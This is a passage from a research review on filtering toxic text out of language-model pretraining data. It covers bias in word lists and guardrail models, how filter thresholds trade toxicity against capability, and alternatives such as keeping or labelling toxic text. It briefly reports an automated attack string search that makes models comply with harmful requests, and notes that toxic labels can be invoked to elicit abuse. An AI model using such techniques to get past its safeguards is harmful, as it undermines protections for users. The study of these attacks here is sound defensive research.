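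Xu and colleagues compared dialects using pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions. With the second steering method at an extreme setting, the ratio rose to almost 400, though that setting also damaged the model's performance on White-aligned English.

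Crowdworkers then compared how the adjusted models and the original model continued 100 half-finished tweets. The adjusted models wrote less toxic text, but they tended to change the subject when the tweet was in African American English.

According to Xu and colleagues, raters who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse targets minorities, so the words for these groups are common in toxic examples. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat both the dialect and the names of the groups as signs of toxicity. The same labels can mislead a pretraining filter. But Xu and colleagues adjusted an already trained model rather than pretraining a new one on filtered text, so their figures don't measure how much harm a pretraining filter would do.

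### Mentions of women

Besides surveying developers' methods, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran an experiment on text about people. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, found the names in them and looked these up in a database of 10.8 million people drawn from Wikidata, the data collection connected to Wikipedia. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify, roughly four fifths of them men. They divided the people by gender and into "Western" and "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans. Then they applied seven filters. The table gives the percentage of mentions each one removed.

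| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list, as used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, an open classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
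| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter modelled on popular web links | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The Shutterstock list removed Western women almost twice as often as Western men. The relative gap was larger for two classifiers, although they removed less than 1 percent of any group. Perspective removed the groups at almost the same rate. Some removals were plainly mistakes, since the phrases that most often triggered the Hatebase list included "married to".

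The quality filters removed far more text, and more of it was about men. They were of little use against toxicity, because both kept a larger share of the sentences that the word lists or classifiers had flagged as toxic than of sentences overall. The Wikipedia filter kept 90.5 percent of the flagged sentences and 85 percent of all sentences, according to the table of results. The other quality filter kept 69.3 percent of the flagged sentences and 55 percent of all sentences.

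The experiment counts only people with a Wikidata entry, so it doesn't cover private individuals or identify who wrote the pages. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied writers more directly in *AboutMe*, using the "about me" or "about us" pages of 10.3 million websites. They tested filters for quality and for English, not toxicity. One set of rules, which checks things like length and repetition, removed 16 percent of pages from counsellors' sites and 42 percent from jewellery designers' sites. Pages from the most heavily filtered sites were often product lists, or had probably consisted mainly of pictures.

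### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrail models

Stranisci, Hardmeier and three colleagues extended this work in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* and examined sentences that mention a gender or a region of the world. They compared four filters with three guardrail models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the academic MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that each system flagged.

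| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

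All three guardrail models flagged transgender people and women more often than the comparison groups. Of the four filters, only the Shutterstock list showed a large gap. Three of the filters did not over-flag transgender people, although the researchers conclude that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups.

Of the filters, the Shutterstock list also agreed most closely with the guardrail models, with a kappa of 0.25 for Llama Guard and 0.50 for each of the other two. The remaining filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail model. This could mean that guardrail models react to sexual words much as a list does, or only that they also detect sexual content. All the filters missed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge classed as toxic or as harmful portrayals of a group.

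The percentages look high because the researchers calculated them only for sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. This also makes the groups hard to compare. Suppose the filters together flag 10 percent of all sentences about cisgender people, and the Shutterstock list removes 48.5 percent of those, or about 4.9 percent of the total. If the filters also flag 10 percent of sentences about transgender people, the list removes about 7.7 percent of all sentences about them. But the published rates would be the same if the filters flagged only 6 percent of sentences about transgender people, and the list would then remove about 4.6 percent, slightly less than for cisgender people.

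The results by region are even less reliable. Llama Guard flagged 95.9 percent of sentences mentioning Central America and 6.5 percent of those mentioning Western Europe. Some regions had as few as 50 sentences, and rates near 100 percent could come from a batch of similar advertisements on a few sites. The margins of error assume that every sentence is independent, so they would not account for this.

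Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, considering the harm of keeping it and the harm of deleting it. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrail models flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence from a review that praises "a blonde baby dyke" as one of a film's most compelling characters. Their most common reasons for keeping text were that it gave practical information, expressed a political view or represented a group.

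The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and such sentences are more likely to be doubtful cases, so these figures don't mean that nine out of ten removals from a real crawl are mistakes. Agreement among the students was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46. Advertisements for sex work divided opinion particularly sharply. In 41 cases the stated harm of keeping a sentence was that it treated sex workers as goods, and in 22 cases the stated harm of removing one was that it made them invisible.

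### When unequal removal is not a mistake

Someone defending the filters could reply that pornography mentions women more than men, and that hateful pages are full of the names of the groups they attack. A perfect filter would then remove more text about those groups. If a share *h* of the text about a group is harmful, and the filter has recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*, then

share removed = *hR* + (1 − *h*)*F*

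A filter might catch 90 percent of harmful text and wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless text, whichever group the text is about. It would remove 2.9 percent of the text about a group if 1 percent of that text is harmful, and 10.8 percent if 10 percent is harmful. The share removed would be nearly four times as large in the second case, even though the filter wrongly flags harmless text at the same rate in both.

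There is good evidence that this accounts for part of the gap. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that only 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Among Western women, the filters in Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment removed pornographic actors most often, although that was not one of these women's five most common occupations in the samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that such removal is not necessarily bad.

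The reply is harder to defend for dialect. The blocklist removed 6.2 percent of White-aligned pages, so it wrongly removed at most about that share of the harmless ones. If it was equally accurate on African American English, at least 38 percent of those pages would have to be harmful to explain their 42 percent removal rate. That is a high share, but the evidence doesn't rule it out. Deas and colleagues' readers judged 28.9 percent of the African American English texts left in C4 inappropriate for a model to produce, and a larger share of those in the version without the blocklist. However, the readers hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.19), and many of the texts they rejected simply contained disguised swear words.

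Sap and colleagues' test is better evidence of error because it compares false-positive rates on tweets that raters judged inoffensive. A larger share of harmful tweets in one dialect would not by itself explain the gap between false-positive rates of 46.3 percent and 9.0 percent. Neither study by Stranisci and his colleagues reports false-positive rates for each group, so neither can show how much of the unequal removal of women or transgender people is a mistake.

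### Remedies that researchers have tried

Sap and colleagues tried to correct the labels during annotation. They collected five crowdworker ratings for each of 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others also saw its likely dialect or a prompt to think about the author's likely race. The share of ratings that called an African American English tweet offensive to someone fell from 42.5 percent to 33.1 percent with the dialect information and to 30.1 percent with the prompt about race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A dataset maker who copies this method also inherits the dialect model's errors.

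Recruiting raters who speak the dialect avoids some of these problems, but those raters can still disagree on some labels. The three native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text (a kappa of 0.62), but no better than chance on whether the text reinforced stereotypes.

Another option is to raise the threshold for text in a dialect that a filter flags too often. Sabadin and colleagues object that this also lets through more of the abuse aimed at speakers of that dialect. They argue that classifiers both flag harmless text and miss abuse because they judge the form of a message instead of what it does. They tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent guardrail models, on harmful sentences and harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than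 a native speaker.

More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages widened. Sabadin and colleagues also warn against counting only false positives, because a filter that barely works in a language may flag very little of it and so may seem to treat its speakers most fairly.

Dropping the word list would do little for African American English. Deas and colleagues found that it makes up 0.07 percent of the documents in C4 and 0.11 percent in the version without the blocklist. They conclude that the choice of sources probably matters more than the filters. Transcripts of natural conversation, for example, did better than song lyrics or tweets with most of the filters they tested, but few such transcripts are online.

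Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang from subtitles, podcasts and Reddit, and had 33 volunteers check part of the collection. Further training on these sentences lowered a small model's bias score for every community covered by a test of anti-queer bias. A separate comparison of models trained on different mixes of web data found that those with the lowest bias scores were worse at predicting queer slang. A developer who relied on the bias test alone could therefore choose a data mix that makes the model worse at understanding the people the test is meant to protect.

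## Does removing toxic text from pretraining data make a model better or worse?

Removing toxic text from pretraining data can make a model better in some ways and worse in others. In the experiments so far, all but the mildest filters made models write less toxic text, but usually also made them worse at recognising it. The effects on how well models do unrelated tasks and how much they favour social stereotypes are less certain.

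### Early tests of toxic output

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual test. It takes 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's range of scores, and cuts each in half. A model writes 25 continuations of each opening, and Perspective scores them. The main result is the share of openings that get at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

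GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 48 percent of the harmless openings, but that doesn't mean half of its output was toxic. If every continuation has the same chance *p* of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>25</sup>

which equals 0.48 when *p* is about 2.6 percent. The true average is somewhat higher, because some openings are riskier than others.

Gehman and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on documents with low toxicity scores, and the share fell to 23 percent. Further training on toxic documents raised it to 77 percent. Preventing GPT-2 from writing any word on the Shutterstock list lowered the share only to 43 percent, so Perspective still flagged plenty of text without those words.

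GPT-2 had already learned from toxic text before this extra training. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on filtered versions of C4. Their strictest filter removed every document that Perspective scored above 0.05, leaving 22 percent. The share of harmless openings with a toxic continuation fell from 44 to 17 percent. When the openings were tweets, human raters judged about 10 percent of the unfiltered model's continuations toxic, compared with 2 to 4 percent for the filtered model.

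The filtered model was worse at predicting text, roughly matching an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage was 34.9 percent, compared with 50.1 percent without filtering. A toxicity classifier built on the model's internal representations also performed slightly worse, with F1 falling from 0.78 to 0.73. Filtering hurt prediction most on toxic text, and more on African American English than on White-aligned English.

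Perspective selected the training data and also scored the output, so its errors affected both. After strong filtering, human raters judged most of the high-scoring continuations harmless. Among continuations from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay". As real toxicity falls, false alarms make up a larger share of what the test counts as toxic, so a lower score no longer reliably means less abuse.

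By this measure, filtering the output worked better than filtering the training data. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and kept the one that a separate classifier rated least toxic. This cut the share of harmless openings followed by a toxic continuation from 44 to 5 percent, without retraining.

### The effect of different thresholds

Longpre and colleagues tested a wider range of filters. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources, quality and toxicity of the data. For the main toxicity experiment, they started from a version of C4 made without its word blocklist and removed documents whose Perspective toxicity score was above a threshold, trying five different thresholds. For one more model, they instead removed the lowest-scoring 8 percent of the data, which scored below 0.06.

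Their measure of toxic output averages three tests, two that use Gehman and colleagues' openings and one that uses prompts about gender, race and religion. To test how well each model recognized toxic text, they trained it further on labelled examples and measured how often it scored a random toxic text above a random harmless one. To test general ability, they trained it to answer questions and scored it on about 30 question sets. The table gives the percentage change in each average, compared with the model trained on unfiltered data.

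| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

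The 0.95 filter had no effect on toxic output, probably because it left in about nine tenths of the text that scored above 0.5.

The 0.3 filter halved toxic output. It also caused the largest drop in the model's ability to recognize toxic text, mostly on DynaHate, a dataset of hateful and harmless text that people wrote to fool classifiers. On the harder of two DynaHate tests, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On *ToxiGen*, which focuses on subtle prejudice, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Perspective tends to give subtle prejudice low scores, so the filter may have left most of it in the training data, where the model could still learn from it.

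The results for question answering are noisier. Scores on biomedical questions fell by 3.0 percent with the 0.9 filter but only 2.5 percent with the 0.3 filter, which removed nearly eight times as much text. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, and their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by almost two points on one of the recognition tests. A change of one or two percent on a single test could therefore easily be chance. The averages are more reliable, and all three move steadily as the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so the trade-off is probably real. The gain of 0.2 percent at 0.95 is too small to mean anything.

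The team repeated the toxicity tests with the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, academic papers and computer code. The effects were in the same direction but smaller. Filtering at a threshold of 0.3 left 60 percent of the data and reduced toxic output by 31 percent and recognition by 2.7 percent.

C4's original word list was less efficient than Perspective. It removed 21 percent of the data and cut toxic output by 26 percent, while Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 removed 14 percent of the data and cut toxic output by 24 percent.

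A developer can't simply copy a threshold from one of these studies. Welbl and colleagues kept 85 percent of documents at a threshold of 0.2, whereas Longpre and colleagues kept only 61 percent of their data at 0.3, even though a higher threshold should keep more. One reason is that Welbl and colleagues used the standard C4, which had already been stripped of every page containing a word on a blocklist. Jigsaw may also have changed its scoring model between the two studies.

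The model trained on data from which the least toxic text had been removed was the best at recognising toxicity on every dataset. Longpre and colleagues recommend this reversed filter to developers who build moderation tools. They also suggest that developers in general should use pretraining to teach models to recognise toxicity, then use other methods to reduce toxic output.

### Missing toxicity or missing text?

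The 0.3 filter removed 39 percent of the training data, so question-answering performance could have fallen because the model had less text overall.

Each model was trained for 88,064 steps, with 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens per step, or about 185 billion tokens in total, so shorter training doesn't explain the difference between them. Models with less data were trained on the same text more often. Dodge and colleagues counted 198 billion tokens in C4 without the blocklist. On that count, the unfiltered model was trained on nearly all of its data once, and the model with the 0.3 filter went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times. These figures are rough because Longpre and colleagues removed duplicates first. Repeating half the data probably does little harm, but the filtered dataset still contained fewer different facts and stories.

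Training another model after deleting the same amount of harmless text would separate the two explanations. Longpre and colleagues didn't do this, but *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) did, using much smaller models.

Their data came from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The collection includes speech to children, children's books, film subtitles and Wikipedia articles. Two classifiers still marked 3.39 percent of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The team read a sample of 200 marked sentences and found that the vast majority were toxic and some contained racist slurs.

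Trhlik and colleagues trained a BERT-like model on the original collection and on three altered versions. They measured performance with tests of grammar and basic knowledge. To measure bias, they counted how often the model rated a stereotyped sentence more likely than its paired counterpart. An unbiased model would do this half the time.

| Change to the data | Performance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
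| Toxic sentences deleted | Slightly worse | Clearly lower |
| Same number of harmless sentences deleted | About the same loss | No comparable fall |
| Toxic sentences rewritten by Llama 3.3 | Slightly better | Slightly lower |

Deleting toxic sentences hurt performance about as much as deleting harmless ones, so the loss on these tests came from having less text, while bias fell because toxic text was removed.

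The comparison also shows that the filter did not reduce bias just by making the model worse. Deleting harmless sentences hurt the model's performance equally but did not reduce its bias as much. This check matters because models that perform better on these tests tend to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine BabyLM models.

For the third version, the team asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to make each toxic sentence harmless without changing its meaning. They discarded the 0.42 percent of sentences that Llama couldn't clean up. They were surprised that bias fell so little, and suggested that Llama's own style and biases may have entered the data. The instruction to preserve meaning may also be responsible, since a faithful rewrite of a crude sentence about how women can't drive would be polite but keep the stereotype.

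This is good evidence about cause and effect, but only for small models and two of the four outcomes. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test toxic output or recognition. They present the toxicity results as curves without exact figures, and they report repeated runs only for a different experiment. They describe small models as a way to find promising methods with little compute, and say researchers should then check those methods on larger models.

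In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the competition's organisers acted on this work by releasing a detoxified version of the training data. They also did so because models trained on the old data had produced hate speech in conversations with a second model meant to teach them.

The BabyLM result makes it more likely that the drop in question-answering performance in Longpre and colleagues' experiment was also due to missing text. But it doesn't explain why their reversed filter, which deleted 8 percent of the data, seemed to improve question answering. If the gain is real, the kind of text a filter removes must matter as well as the amount.

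### Quality and toxicity are different things

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that Google used for its PaLM model. This classifier scores pages higher if they resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9 percent of C4 improved question answering by 2.5 percent. Even when the filter removed more than half the data, question answering stayed 0.7 percent above the unfiltered model's score. Removing text therefore doesn't have to make a model worse, provided that most of that text is of little use.

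The quality filters also raised toxic output by 7 to 11 percent, depending on the threshold. This kind of quality classifier measures how closely a page resembles edited prose, so it can keep a well-written novel full of swearing and threats while removing a polite but worthless advertisement. Books were among the highest-quality sources in the Pile and also contained the most profanity, toxicity and sexual content. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were two and a half times as long as average and tended to have better quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores.

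If the least toxic pages include a lot of short, dull commercial text, removing them works partly as a quality filter, which might explain why the reversed toxicity filter helped. Longpre and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Removing whole sources from the Pile had similar effects. Removing books reduced toxic output by 6.2 percent but also reduced question-answering performance by 2.7 percent. Removing Wikipedia, which made up only 2 percent of the data, increased toxic output by 4.2 percent.

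The increases in toxic output are less certain than the reductions from toxicity filters. Most of the increase after quality filtering comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the margins of error overlap. Removing the highest-quality text instead of the lowest-quality text also raised toxic output, by 9.7 percent, and Longpre and colleagues say that a single quality score can't explain this. The results show that a quality filter can't replace a toxicity filter, as Stranisci and Hardmeier also found.

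In the nurses' thread, a quality filter might discard a kind reply full of spelling mistakes and keep a well-written but contemptuous paragraph, whereas a good toxicity filter would do the opposite.

### Training on everything

The case for quality filters may itself weaken as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which dataset gives the best model if computing power is no obstacle. For a dataset *D*, they looked for

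*L*\*(*D*) = min<sub>*M*, *N*</sub> *L*(*D*, *M*, *N*)

where *M* is the number of parameters, *N* is the length of training and *L* is the model's loss, the logarithm of the perplexity that Xu and colleagues used. In practice, the team trained many models of different sizes for different lengths of time and took the best result for each dataset.

They started with a random sample of Common Crawl containing 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions:

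- One kept only English text, which left 28 percent of the sample.
- One removed pages with a lot of repetition, which left 45 percent.
- One required at least two common English words such as "the" or "with", which left 50 percent.
- One imitated the recipe for RefinedWeb, the dataset that Penedo and colleagues built, which left 13 percent.
- One added the removal of duplicates and a strict quality classifier to the RefinedWeb recipe, which left 2 percent.

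With little computing power, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. A model of 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better with it than with most of the filtered versions. But for models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. The team tested the models on three cleaner datasets, so this advantage didn't come from being better at predicting low-quality text.

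Mohri and colleagues then added pages with their words in random order to the training data. These pages made small models worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually benefited from them in most of the mixtures. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "Paris" and "France". Their explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to learn from bad text without disturbing what it learns from good text, while a small one does not.

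Larger samples need more computing power before the unfiltered version wins. A model of one billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to beat the RefinedWeb version, about three passes through a sample of two billion tokens, and about ten through a sample of ten billion. The team tested these larger samples only against RefinedWeb. They estimate that for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, the unfiltered version would win at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs to date, though they cite a forecast that runs will reach a tenth of 10<sup>30</sup> operations by 2030. The estimate could be far off, because it extends a trend from ten billion tokens to a crawl 24,000 times as large.

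This result is weak evidence about toxicity filters. The five filters select for language and quality, and the team didn't measure toxicity in the data or in the models' output. The original RefinedWeb recipe also blocks adult sites by address, so two of the filters may have removed some pornography, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing it.

The reason that large models tolerate junk may not apply to abuse either. Mohri and colleagues expect harm from text that teaches a wrong continuation, such as many pages claiming that the capital of France is Copenhagen, but they found few pages like that in Common Crawl. For a developer who wants a polite model, an insult after an ordinary opening is also a wrong continuation, and Gehman and colleagues found that models readily produce toxic text from harmless openings. A low loss doesn't show that a model avoids this, because predicting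 abusive text accurately also lowers the loss.

If the result holds at full scale, developers will have less reason to filter toxic text to improve a model's general ability. They would have to justify the filter by its effect on the model's behaviour, and accept that it may make the model somewhat less capable.

### Models of current size

A common approximation is that training takes 6*MN* operations, where *M* is the number of parameters and *N* the number of tokens. This gives about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations for each of Longpre and colleagues' models. The largest runs that Mohri and colleagues mention used about 300,000 times as many. No company seems to have published an experiment in which it trained a model of that size both with and without a toxicity filter.

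Size alone probably doesn't reduce toxic output. GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the small version of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues tested, and was trained on similar kinds of web text. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 50 percent of harmless openings, compared with 48 percent for GPT-2. The mix of training text therefore probably still matters in a large model before any later correction.

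Filtering could do less harm to a large model's ability to recognise abuse, because even a well-filtered dataset of that size contains a lot of it. Suppose a developer has ten trillion tokens, 2 percent of them toxic, and a filter removes nine tenths of the toxic text. That leaves 20 billion toxic tokens, equal to about a ninth of all the tokens that one of Longpre and colleagues' models was trained on. If a model's ability to recognise abuse depends on the number of toxic examples, and its toxic output depends on their share of the data, filtering could make a large model produce less toxic text and still recognise abuse well. Nobody has tested this directly.

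The closest evidence on how model size affects filtering comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which found that removing medical text became more effective as models grew. The same may not hold for toxic text, because medicine is a large body of facts and a model may need far fewer examples to learn how to insult someone.

Longpre and colleagues measured how well models recognised toxic text after further training on thousands of labelled examples. A company today might instead give a large model a written policy and ask whether a text breaks it. The researchers say they can't establish how well their results apply to models that only receive a prompt. Developers also correct a model's behaviour after pretraining, which can change the effect of toxic pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding toxic text made the uncorrected model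 more toxic but the corrected model less toxic.

Harmful tone is the least studied part of the question. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports reducing both implicit and explicit toxicity, but its method suppresses the influence of individual tokens during training instead of deleting documents. The studies that deleted documents mostly scored model output with Perspective, which gives low toxicity scores to subtle contempt. A model could get a perfect score on Gehman and colleagues' test and still be condescending, for example by telling a student nurse how lovely it is that people like her can study nursing now.

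## Is it better to keep, label or rewrite harmful text than to delete it?

Deleting harmful text also deletes examples from which a model could learn to recognise harm. A developer can instead keep the text and correct the model's behaviour later, keep it with a label attached, or rewrite it before training. Each option has beaten deletion on some measure in experiments with small models, but few of those experiments compared the methods under equal conditions.

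### Keeping it

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, four Harvard researchers argue that a model is easier to correct if it has seen plenty of toxic text. Their reasoning starts with how models store concepts. A model represents text internally as lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity tends to correspond to a direction in the space of those lists. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The team measures the overlap, or entanglement, of concept *i* as

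*E<sub>i</sub>* = max<sub>*j* ≠ *i*</sub> | *v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>* |

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The result is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and close to 1 if it almost coincides with one of them.

When the directions for two concepts overlap, suppressing one concept also affects the other. Moving the model's internal state a distance *a* along *v<sub>i</sub>* also moves it by *a*(*v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*) along *v<sub>j</sub>*. If the direction for insults lies close to the one for anatomy, suppressing insults also disrupts answers about anatomy.

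The team expected rare concepts to be the most entangled, and tested this on a tiny model that had to fit 12 artificial patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with the others. As the team added examples of these rare patterns, their entanglement fell towards the other patterns' average of about 0.8.

For a more realistic test, the team trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. They trained further versions on the same C4 text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, with the posts making up 5 to 25 percent of the data. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations detected toxic sentences better in the version with the most 4chan text. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but it was larger in a few parts of the network.

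The table shows how toxic the models' continuations of *ToxiGen* sentences were, on a scale from 0 to 100 based on Perspective's scores.

| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
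| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. DPO hardly changed the toxicity of the model trained on C4 alone, but nearly halved that of the model trained with 4chan posts. Steering finds the 30 parts of the network that best detect toxicity and pushes their activations away from it while the model writes. The strong steering that gave the 4chan model its toxicity score of 2.6 also nearly doubled its perplexity on ordinary web text. Weak steering had little effect on perplexity.

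Ordinary fine-tuning left the two models less than two points apart. The benefit of keeping toxic text therefore depends on the later correction, and a developer who skips that correction ends up with a more toxic model.

The team also attacked the models with a program that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46 percent of the time on the C4 model and 38.5 percent on the 4chan model. With 200 prompts per model, the difference between the two steered models could be due to chance.

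The experiment used one small model and one source of toxic text, and the result may depend heavily on that source. 4chan posts have their own slang and format, so the model may have learned "4chan" as a distinct style that later training can suppress. It might not separate insults as cleanly when they are scattered through otherwise ordinary pages.

The experiment also used an unnaturally high proportion of toxic text. Most corrections worked best with 10 percent 4chan text, but the Microsoft team's survey found that only about 0.2 percent of Common Crawl pages promoted hate or violence. With 5 percent 4chan text, the score after DPO was 33.9, so the benefit was about half as large as at 10 percent. A developer who simply stopped filtering might see almost no benefit. The researchers advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

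Their argument also depends on toxicity being a way of writing that training can suppress, so it doesn't apply to instructions for making weapons.

### Labelling it

A label lets a model learn from a harmful sentence while marking it as something not to imitate. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this on models the size of the smallest GPT-2. They scored each sentence of the training data with Detoxify and put one of two markers in front of it, meaning "good" or "bad". Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the overall probability of a text *x*, which mixes the two kinds:

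*p*(*x*) = *p*(good) *p*(*x* | good) + *p*(bad) *p*(*x* | bad)

In conditional training, a model trained with markers learns the two conditional probabilities separately. When someone uses the model, the software inserts the "good" marker first, so the model generates text from *p*(*x* | good) alone.

Labeling the training text with markers cut the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Deleting the worst documents was the second most effective method. Korbak and colleagues repeated the remaining text so that the filtered model trained on the same number of tokens, but it was still less accurate than a normally trained model at guessing the last word of a passage. The model trained with markers was slightly more accurate than the normally trained one.

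A model trained normally, with markers added only for the last half or last tenth of training, produced more toxic text than one trained with markers from the start. Markers also did not make a model safe against deliberate provocation. When another model was used to search for prompts that would produce abuse, it was still finding more effective ones at the end of ten rounds.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used plain English for the label. They divided documents into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. If the last post in the nurses' thread were a sample by itself, the training line might read:

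> This is a toxic post. Post: Nobody wants you on a ward, you r-tard.

The team added such a sentence to 90 percent of the samples that scored 0.5 or more, and a "non-toxic" version to 90 percent of those that scored below 0.1. They left the rest, about 65 percent of the data, unlabelled. A second version of the method added a score, such as "toxicity: 0.5", instead of a sentence.

On Gehman and colleagues' test, the sentence labels reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation by 61 percent, averaged over models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones reduced it by 17 percent. With a model of 8.3 billion parameters, the labels reduced it by 69.5 percent and replacement by 19.6 percent.

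That comparison makes labeling look better than it is. The 61 percent figure applies only when the prompt begins with the non-toxic instruction, and most of the gain disappeared without it. The filtered model had no such instruction. The result does show that labels give the developer a working control, which deletion can't provide.

Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that anyone who writes the toxic instruction instead will get toxic text. Labels therefore offer little protection in a model that anyone can download.

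Labels also inherit the classifier's mistakes, with worse consequences than a filter's misses. Perspective scored the remark "So you make the coffee and he does the work?" at 0.07, so it would be labeled non-toxic. A filter that misses this remark only leaves it in the data, whereas labeling would present it to the model as an example of acceptable writing. Hartmann and colleagues later found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input. If it was already doing so when the labels were made, each label described only the opening lines of a sample many times that long.

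The Harvard team tried both kinds of label on Olmo-1B, which allows a rough comparison with keeping toxic text. On *ToxiGen*, the labelled models scored 22.0 and 19.0, better than the 27.5 for training on 4chan text followed by DPO. But on Gehman and colleagues' openings, they scored 28.3 and 30.1, much worse than the 13.0 for 4chan text and DPO.

Developers can also penalise toxic text during training without deleting it. Korbak and colleagues trained a model to make each token of a toxic sentence less likely. It resisted attempts to provoke toxic output better than any other model they tested, but did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage. *IF-GUIDE* chooses which tokens to penalise by estimating how much each one contributed to toxic output. Making these estimates with a large model would take a lot of computation, but a proxy model with 7.5 times fewer parameters worked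 well enough. The paper reports up to ten times less toxicity than in an uncorrected model.

### Rewriting it

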